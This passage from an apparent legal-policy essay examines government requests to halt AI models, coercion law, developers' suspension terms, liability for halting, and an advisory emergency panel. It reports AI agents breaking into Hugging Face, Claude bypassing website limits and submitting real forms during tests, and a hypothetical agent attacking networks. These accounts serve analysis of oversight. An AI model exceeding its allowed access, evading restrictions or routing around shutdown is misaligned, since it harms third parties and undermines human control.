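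Legion filed its case on 23 June and dropped it once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if the order was too short-lived to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face another. But the plaintiff has to continue the case, and a company that has its tools back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. Anthropic and its customers therefore bore their own losses, and officials who want to use the same power again will face no ruling against it.

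### What the President authorised

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

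The order adds that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory system of licences or permits, but it does not promise that the government will not require them. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export-control law, and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The order therefore gave Anthropic no basis for resisting the directive and Commerce no basis for issuing it.

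The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

The government's lawyers had few better options. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) had looked in May for a power to make developers submit their models for testing and found none that was likely to hold up legally. They considered the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs, but judged it a poor fit. They recommended voluntary testing, partly because it would help developers avoid compulsory measures.

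The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It concerns AI in general, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A voluntary commitment gives no official the power to halt a model, though a firm that advertised its commitment and then ignored it might face a claim for deceiving its customers.

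### Two requests

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI complied, although RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, about two weeks later. Perez traces the government's involvement to testing agreements that OpenAI had signed voluntarily in 2024.

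The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order was by then voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reached the same conclusion. The timing supports them, and so does Kessler's testimony. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

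Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department gave companies another reason to be careful. In February, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts. A developer that refuses this government's demands might still suffer harm to its business even if it wins in court.

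The other request concerned cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic had found that unreleased models could discover weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and they told the government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cited a 3 December *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, but it was unclear whether every company had agreed. He attributed the request partly to a fear that China would steal the results.

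In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described consulting closely with the government about what to disclose and when, but they did not mention a pause. Three days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

VandeHei thought the cooperation was sensible. He may be right about the cryptography, since publishing a method of attack before anyone can defend against it would be reckless. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". Another Just Security article predicted that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no statute behind it. But if the government only makes requests and the companies agree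 to them, the courts may never have a case to decide.

### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have mostly considered this question in cases about speech. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable reading. The commission could not ban books or punish sellers, but it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One wholesaler withdrew the listed books, and their publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not "lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

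*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not threaten them with government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood her to be making a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless gave Vullo qualified immunity, so a plaintiff with a valid coercion claim may still recover no damages.

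*Murthy v. Missouri*, from the same year, shows how hard it can be for anyone other than the company to challenge government pressure in court. Two states and five social media users sued officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun restricting such posts for their own reasons, and the Court ruled as it did because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials had caused particular restrictions or were likely to cause more.

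Legion seems to have drafted its complaint with this problem in mind. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's claim that Anthropic "took no independent action" and acted only under threat of enforcement. The claim is convincing for Legion's Canadian developers, whom the directive covered. An American customer with only American staff would have had a harder case, because the government never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. Still, the government could hardly have expected any other result from a 90-minute deadline.

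On the facts known so far, OpenAI could make a respectable argument that the government coerced it over GPT-5.6. Kessler's bureau had just shown that it could force a developer to withdraw a model, and his later remark comes close to a threat, although he made it after OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI would also have to show that releasing a model is a form of speech, which courts have not settled, and that the government wanted to suppress that speech rather than prevent cyberattacks. The cryptography request involves speech more clearly. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But no reports mention a threat, and the two companies describe a collaboration, so a court would probably consider the request persuasion rather than coercion.

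### What the firm or its customers could claim

Suppose an official quietly asks the developer behind the pharmacy chain's advice service to switch it off, and hints at trouble if it refuses. The developer's best hope is a court order requiring the government to stop. To get one, it would sue the agency, or the official in an official capacity, under the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act. Suits under the Act normally require a final decision with legal consequences, and a friendly telephone call may not count. The developer is very unlikely to win damages from the official personally, for the same reasons that protect most federal regulators.

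The remaining remedy is compensation for property the government has taken, but a developer that agreed to a request would have to prove that it had no real choice. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers claimed that the government had made General Motors and Chrysler cancel their franchises as a condition of the 2009 bailout. A federal appeals court accepted that this could be a taking from the dealers if the government had coerced the manufacturers rather than just persuading them. The dealers eventually lost because they could not prove that their franchises would have been worth anything without the bailout.

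The pharmacy chain lost only a contract, so it would face an older precedent. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one mill would produce the following year, and a company with a valuable contract to buy some of it got nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. If Legion had sought compensation for its contractual right to Fable 5, its claim would probably have failed for the same reason.

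### Who protects a firm that complies

The chain might sue the developer instead, and the developer's protection then depends on what exactly it obeyed.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act offers companies the best protection. Nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order under that Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange had settled with Vietnam veterans and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court held that section 707 gave them a defence to lawsuits but no right to reimbursement.

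The section can even cover informal requests. During the Vietnam War, officials pressed McDonnell Douglas to put military aircraft ahead of civilian ones, often without a formal order. Eastern Air Lines received its jets late, sued, and won more than $24 million from a jury. An appeals court reversed the verdict in 1976, because the government had used informal pressure to carry out priorities that the Act authorised.

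So a developer that halted a model at an official's request would want to know whether the request was made under the Defense Production Act. In June 2026 the government was not acting under that Act. The export-control statute has no obvious equivalent to section 707, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its contracts and on the general rule that excuses a party that obeys a government order in good faith. Like section 707, that rule applies even if the order turns out to be invalid. OpenAI had only a request, but it probably owed nobody anything because it had not yet sold general access to GPT-5.6. A firm that withdrew a working product only because of a request would be in a much weaker position.

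The Bush administration asked telephone companies to help with the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In January 2006 customers brought a class action against AT&T, *Hepting v. AT&T*. They relied partly on Mark Klein, a retired technician, who described a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the agency. That July Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He held that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal. The law already protected companies that had a court order, or the Attorney General's written certification that they did not need one.

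Congress gave the companies immunity in July 2008. The new statute required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had received written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Walker dismissed dozens of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Like the Civil War indemnity act, the statute cancelled the victims' claims instead of paying them. A separate suit against the government ended in 2022 without a final ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

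At least one company, Qwest, reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. Its former chief executive said it refused because the agency had no warrant. The companies that agreed spent more than two years in court before Congress protected them, and they could not have counted on that protection.

### A Roman comparison

The five questions from San Francisco give these answers.

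| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research | Telephone surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who calls for action?** | The Commerce Department, by order | The administration, by request | The NSA, according to reports it disputes | The Bush administration, by request |
| **Who acts?** | Anthropic | OpenAI | The companies, if they paused | AT&T and others |
| **Which rule does the act break?** | Perhaps the limits of export-control law, which bind Commerce | Probably none | None known | Federal surveillance law |
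| **Who judges?** | Nobody, since Legion withdrew | Nobody | Nobody | A court, until Congress intervened |
| **Who pays?** | Anthropic and its customers | OpenAI and the customers who waited | The companies, in lost research | The customers under surveillance |

The request about GPT-5.6 was a non-binding emergency mandate much like the Senate's decree, as was the request about cryptography, if the NSA made it. The Fable directive was different because Commerce claimed to impose a legal duty. If the department lacked that power, the command Anthropic obeyed had no more legal force than the Senate's advice, even though it came with a threat of prison.

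OpenAI, unlike a consul, did not risk a trial, because a company may delay its own product whenever it likes. This makes a private halt much safer for the person who carries it out, but it also means there is no later trial at which someone might examine whether the danger was real. The telephone companies are a closer parallel to Opimius, because they broke the ordinary rules on the assurance of a body that could not change those rules. Their eventual immunity was more secure than Cicero's because it came from a legislature with the power to grant it.

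Private firms are also easier to pressure than Scaevola was. He refused to use force in 133 BC, and the Senate could not punish him. An AI developer may depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to hire foreign engineers. It may also have its own reasons to agree, particularly if its competitors have to stop too. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a firm complied because it saw the danger or because it feared the consequences of refusing.

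The Senate at least passed its decree openly. Romans knew which magistrates it had called on, so a tribune like Decius could put the one responsible on trial. In December 2026 the public could not be sure that the NSA had asked for a pause or that any company had agreed to one.

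## When a developer halts a system on its own authority

A developer can switch off its own model without waiting for a request from the NSA or anyone else. It has no emergency power of the kind a statute might give a regulator, but it rarely needs one, because it controls the servers and has a contract with each customer. A householder who pulls down his own house to stop a fire is in a similar position. He needs nobody's permission, but if he has lodgers, what he owes them depends on their leases.

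### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes that "there is a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Anthropic may also do so if the customer breaks the rules, if the law forbids the service, if the service becomes much more expensive to provide, or if a supplier suspends or ends its service to Anthropic.

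Suppose the pharmacy chain has built its advice service on Claude, Anthropic's model, and the service begins to recommend dangerous doses. The chain may not have broken any rule, and the danger is to patients rather than to the service. Anthropic could argue that a serious fault in the model is a risk to the service, but the clause does not mention harm to outsiders such as patients. Anthropic could also end the contract without giving a reason, but only after 30 days' notice.

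OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses fits this case better. OpenAI may suspend a customer to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes any use of the service that could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm" to a third party. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and restore access promptly. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found much the same rules on suspension, refunds and liability in the January 2026 version.

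Individual users have less protection against a sudden halt. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it suspend or discontinue its services "at any time without notice to you". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, let it suspend a person whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

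| | Notice of a halt | Refund | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, businesses** | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | None promised for a suspension | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| **OpenAI, businesses** | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless there is no time | None, unless the law or the agreement provides for one | Fees from the previous 12 months, with exceptions |
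| **Anthropic, consumers** | None required | Pro rata if Anthropic ends a subscription bought on its website and the user has done nothing wrong | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| **OpenAI, consumers** | In advance if it discontinues a service | Prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

Large buyers can negotiate better terms. In April 2026 the US government approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies that allows a suspension to last only as long as reasonably necessary. It also requires OpenAI to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service, and its cap on damages does not apply to injuries or deaths caused by OpenAI's negligence. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that some companies also want contracts that let them stop a supplier's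 AI themselves. A hospital might worry more about the supplier cutting off the AI, and ask for advance notice and an older model to fall back on.

### Liability for stopping

A customer seeking compensation for business lost during a halt would first have to show that the developer broke the contract. That is difficult if the developer stayed within its suspension clause, and Anthropic also says it accepts "no liability" for the consequences of a suspension. A claim over a halt outside the clause would still face the problem that Anthropic never promised uninterrupted service.

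Even if the customer proves a breach, both companies' business terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages. California law governs these contracts for American customers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. To avoid these limits, the customer would therefore need to show that the halt was also a wrong apart from the breach. OpenAI's cap has an exception for "willful misconduct", which a customer might try to apply to any deliberate halt, though it would be strange to call switching off a dangerous model to protect patients misconduct.

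Patients and others who depend on the customer have no contract with the developer, so the caps do not bind them. But the developer may owe them no duty to keep the service running. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the electricity company was not liable to him, because his landlord, not Strauss, had bought the power for that part of the building. The judges feared that a wider duty would expose the company to almost unlimited claims.

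A patient whose hospital lost its AI system would face the same argument. But the power company failed by accident, whereas a developer chooses when to halt its system. A court might well be less sympathetic to a developer that knew doctors were relying on the model and cut them off without a warning it could easily have given.

### Liability for not stopping

If the developer leaves a dangerous model running, people the model hurts may bring claims against it. To win a negligence claim, they would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have stopped or restricted the model, and that doing so would have prevented the injury. The claim would depend heavily on what the developer knew. Inaction would be hard to defend after forty complaints from pharmacists about the model's dosage answers, whereas one strange answer would prove little.

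The victims might also claim that the model was a defective product. A federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after using the chatbot. The case settled before a final ruling. A new European directive expressly treats software as a product and bars companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. It applies to products first sold from 9 December 2026.

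American law rarely requires a manufacturer to recall a product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product-liability law, which many courts follow, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. That rule makes some sense for a toaster that is already in a buyer's home, but much less for a hosted model, because the developer supplies every new answer and can stop doing so within minutes.

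Bhargava points out that it may be very hard to establish whether the model, the customer's data or the customer's supervision caused an injury. A 2025 California law bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a developer may still be able to make its customer pay. OpenAI's standard business agreement makes customers cover claims that arise from their own applications, so the pharmacy chain might have to pay for a patient's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic asks for this mainly when the customer has misused the service or supplied the data at issue.

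Regulators can also impose penalties. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, article 20 will require a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Customers would have little ground to complain if a developer halted its system to meet this duty.

An example with invented figures shows how these rules might affect the decision. A developer has evidence that its model may be giving dangerous medical advice, and needs ten days to find out. If it halts the model for those ten days, it loses $4 million in fees and its customers lose another $20 million. If it leaves the model running and the advice is dangerous, patients suffer $30 million of harm. The developer expects to pay only half of that, because some victims will not sue and others will fail to prove what injured them.

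Under its contracts, the developer owes its customers nothing for the halt, so it compares only its own $4 million in lost fees with $15 million in possible damages. Halting is cheaper for it if the chance of real danger is above 27%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would compare $24 million with $30 million and halt only if the chance were above 80%. When the chance is between 27% and 80%, the developer protects itself at its customers' expense by halting.

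If the developer had to pay its customers' losses, which might seem fairer, it would never halt. Halting would cost it $24 million, more than the $15 million it would pay for continuing even if the danger were certain. In this example, it has the right incentive only if it pays in full for both kinds of harm.

These thresholds depend on the sums involved. If the possible harm to patients were $300 million, the developer would halt at about 3%, while the calculation for everyone would justify a halt at 8%, and few people would object to the difference. A developer may also halt because it does not want to hurt anyone, or delay because it fears bad publicity.

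Suppose one of the customers is a hospital that paid $1 million in fees over the previous year and loses $3 million because of the halt. If the halt broke an Anthropic-style contract, the hospital could claim at most $1 million. The contract also excludes lost revenue and the cost of a replacement service, so the hospital might recover only the fees for the ten days of service it missed, about $27,000, and only if it had paid in advance. Like the merchants in the New York fire, it would bear most of the loss although it had done nothing wrong.

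Both developers send disputes with business customers to private arbitration. If an arbitrator ruled that a halt was unjustified, the public might never hear about it, and the ruling would not bind the next arbitrator.

### How far the developer's control extends

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that its operators no longer control. Different parties can carry out each of them.

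| Step | Response | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, deployer |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator |
| 5 | Force a disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, firms that rent out data-centre space |
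| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government |

The developer has a role only in the first three steps. After that, it needs help from the companies that own the buildings, cables and power lines. A court could order an unwilling data-centre operator to act, but that takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly either. They add that cutting it might not be enough, because backup generators kept data centres running when their grid connections failed in two recent events.

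Where the model runs determines how many of those three steps the developer can take. The developer has the most control over a service it hosts itself.

Anthropic also offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which complicates a halt. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud, those customers contracted directly with Anthropic, although the model ran on Google's platform. But the cloud partner operates the machines, so Anthropic might need its help to halt the model quickly. The partner can also cut Anthropic off first. Anthropic's current business terms let it suspend customers when a supplier does this, so the customers would still bear their own losses.

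The developer has much less control if it licenses the weights to a customer that runs them privately. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations on rented machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or the hardware. If the agent starts breaking into hospitals, the developer can ask the firm to stop, end the licence and seek a court order, but it can't switch anything off. It could have demanded the power to shut the agent down remotely when it negotiated the licence, though a customer that wants to run a model privately may well refuse.

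Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can only remove its own copy, warn users and ask other websites to take theirs down. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, conclude that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult at that point. They suggest restricting the open release of models with high-risk capabilities. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so copies can run in many small places that nobody is watching. The old rule about recalls fits this case fairly well, because the developer, like the maker of the toaster, no longer has the product.

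### What Hugging Face and Anthropic stopped

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company stopped the intrusion by AI agents that July. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort real threats from harmless activity, detected the break-in. The company closed the flaw that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the incident to the police.

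Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It did not need to know, because it was defending its own property and owed an intruder no notice. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test four days later, and further investigations found that about 700 of its agents had taken part. Hugging Face had only shut the agents out, and somebody at OpenAI had to act to stop them from running.

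Other companies' safeguards against attacks also delayed Hugging Face's investigation of the one it had suffered. The investigators wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that nobody could withdraw, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a model of their own ready, but not that developers should drop such filters.

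Anthropic overrode its own systems that October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, while Claude kept running and remained available to customers.

Anthropic had already taken smaller steps. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved some teams to other work, and each had to meet set security criteria before returning. The pause therefore had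 a condition for ending, which most laws on halting AI lack.

Although these decisions probably slowed Anthropic's research, none of them took a product away from a paying customer. They are good evidence that a developer will voluntarily restrict its own work, but much weaker evidence that it would withdraw a profitable model that hospitals depend on.

### Interfering with somebody else's system

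If Hugging Face had located the machines directing the attack and disabled them remotely, it would have been entering somebody else's computers, and owning its own servers would not have given it the right to do that. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately, and it allows some victims to sue. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not companies that strike back in self-defence. Members of Congress proposed a limited exemption for such companies in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill passed.

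Using AI to strike back could increase the legal risk. Perez notes that Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

A company that can wait for a judge can seek legal authority to act. In 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal court to order that 277 internet domains be disconnected because criminals were using them to control a network of infected computers called Waledac. The owner of those domains had no say beforehand, but a judge had examined the evidence.

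If there is no time even for that, the company might plead necessity. The best-known American case on private necessity is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm arose. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage.

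The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving would have been reckless. The shipowner still had to pay the $500, because his crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court compared him to a starving man who may take food without guilt but ought to pay for it when he can. If the storm had simply thrown the ship against the dock, he would have owed nothing. Justice Lewis dissented because he thought a dock owner who accepts ships for payment also accepts the risk of storms.

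Geary, by contrast, paid nothing, because he was saving a town and not his own property. A company that disabled a stranger's server to protect a city's water supply could perhaps avoid paying on the same ground. If it was protecting its own business, it would have to pay under the rule in *Vincent*. In many cases the company would be protecting both, and it would have an incentive to emphasise the water supply.

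*Vincent* seems the better rule for large technology companies. It lets them act in an emergency but requires them to compensate the person who bears the loss, which gives them a reason to compare that loss with what they hope to save. However, it covers only compensation. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that a criminal statute does not mention, so a company could pay for the damage and still face prosecution. *Vincent* also does not help a hospital whose supplier halts a model, because the developer has switched off its own property and not used anyone else's.

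### Promises to stop

Developers have also promised in advance to stop under certain conditions. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs the code agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks to be acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must reduce them before going ahead, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

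The company makes that judgment using criteria it wrote. The European Commission cannot fine it merely for breaking the code, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the code is one way to show they have done so. A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 would lose that evidence, and the Commission could then use its powers under the Act, including a withdrawal order under article 93. Patients and customers cannot enforce the code.

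Several developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Developers can usually change these commitments. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly announced the change.

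California has made these frameworks partly enforceable. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They may change it, but must publish the new version and explain any major change within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, halting the model for ten days would cost the developer $4 million, so a single penalty would not be enough to make it keep a promise to stop.

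## Whether an advisory emergency decree could work for AI incidents

California can fine a developer for breaking its own promise to stop, but only long after the model has done damage. A government that cannot order a halt could still appoint an expert panel to declare an emergency and urge others to act, much as the Senate urged the consuls. A hypothetical incident helps to show what such a declaration might achieve.

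Forty American hospitals use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to assign beds, order medicines and schedule shifts. Its developer runs it on servers rented from a cloud host. One Friday evening, several water companies and clinics that have never used the agent report that someone is logging in to their networks with stolen passwords and deleting files. The traffic comes from the agent's servers. Either the agent is doing this itself, or a criminal has taken over some of its accounts, in which case closing those accounts would end the attack.

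Finding out whether the agent is responsible will take three days. If it is and it keeps running, the outside organisations will lose $30 million. Halting it for that long would cost the developer $1 million in fees and the hospitals $9 million in extra staff and cancelled operations, assuming they can keep their patients safe at that price.

The national AI regulator has no statutory power to order a halt, but its expert panel meets by video that night. The panel puts the chance that the agent is responsible at 60%, declares an emergency and urges everyone who can prevent further damage to do so. On these figures that is good advice, because leaving the agent running would do $18 million of damage on average, while a halt would cost $10 million in all. A halt makes sense whenever the chance that the agent is responsible is above one in three.

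### The regulator orders a halt

Suppose first that the head of the regulator emails the developer an order to halt the agent, knowing she has no power to give it.

The regulator also cannot carry out the order herself. Perez lists six places where somebody can interrupt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. Developers, their customers, cloud hosts, chip makers and utilities control most of these, and she cannot act at any of them. The developer's staff must also check that the email is genuine, because anyone who could forge such an order could shut down the software of forty hospitals.

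If the developer obeys, the regulator and the developer have acted together after the panel called for action. The order exceeds the regulator's own powers. A court could rule on that if the developer or a hospital sued, but the agent would probably be running again before the hearing. The hospitals lose their $9 million and the developer its $1 million, while official immunity protects the regulator from paying damages. The panel's declaration makes little difference. It cannot give the regulator the missing power, and although it helps show that she acted in good faith, she has little need of that evidence.

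### The developer halts the agent

The declaration matters more if the developer makes its own decision. Suppose that before Friday's meeting, the outside organisations expected to recover only 5% of their losses from the developer, because they would struggle to prove that it knew of the danger. Carrying on would then cost it an expected $900,000 (5% of $18 million), slightly less than the fees it would lose by halting. After the declaration, the developer can no longer plead ignorance. If the share it expects to pay rises to 50%, the expected cost becomes $9 million and halting is much cheaper. A statement with no legal force can therefore change a company's behaviour, because negligence depends partly on what the company knew.

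The same pressure can also make the developer halt when a halt would do more harm than good. If the panel had declared an emergency on a 20% chance, the expected damage from carrying on would be $6 million, less than the $10 million cost of a halt. The developer would still halt, because halting would cost it only $1 million, while carrying on would cost it an expected $3 million. The panel would need to count the hospitals' losses from a halt before declaring an emergency, because the developer has little reason to.

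The developer might first try an override that blocks the agent's access to outside networks but lets it keep managing beds. But Perez warns that an agent that loses one tool may find another route. Even after a complete halt, medicine orders the agent has already sent may still go through, and hospital staff would have to track them down.

In this case, the developer acts on the panel's call. It probably breaks no rule if its contracts let it suspend a service that endangers outsiders. If a hospital disagrees, a private arbitrator may decide the dispute. The hospitals again bear most of the burden.

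### The cloud host cuts the service

Suppose the developer blames a criminal and refuses to halt the agent, but the cloud host reads the same declaration and switches off the machines.

The host knows much less than the developer about what it is stopping. It can see suspicious traffic but may not know which machines the hospitals depend on. It may also take down the developer's other products. If the agent's program and the model run on different companies' machines, the host stops only one of them, and the developer can start the program again elsewhere.

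Cloud contracts commonly let a host suspend a customer whose use threatens other people. The developer has every reason to sue, and it could argue that the evidence on Friday night was too weak to justify a suspension. A court or arbitrator would then decide whether the host's fear was reasonable, and the panel's declaration would be good evidence that it was. Geary's lawyers wanted the California court to use the judgment of "discreet men" in much the same way. If the host loses, it may owe the developer damages up to the limit in their contract, but the hospitals have no contract with the host and would find it hard to recover anything.

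This is the closest of the three cases to a consul's position. The host acts at its own risk on the advice of a body that cannot protect it, and someone with a grievance can sue it. It may also share a ruthless consul's motives, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models and might profit from a rival's setback.

### A statute or an indemnity instead

| | Who calls for action? | Who acts? | Which rule does the act break? | Who judges? | Who pays? |
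|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator orders a halt without power** | The panel | The regulator, through the developer | The limits on the regulator's powers | A court, if anyone sues | Hospitals $9 million, developer $1 million |
| **Developer halts** | The panel | The developer | Probably none | Perhaps an arbitrator | Hospitals $9 million, developer $1 million |
| **Cloud host cuts service** | The panel | The host | Perhaps its contract with the developer | A court or arbitrator | The same, unless the developer recovers its loss from the host |
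| **Statutory order** | The official named in the statute | The developer | None, if the statute's conditions are met | The court named in the statute | The same, unless the statute provides compensation |
| **Promise of indemnity** | The government | Whoever trusts the promise | The same rule as without the promise | The same judge as without the promise | Taxpayers, but only for what the actor owes |

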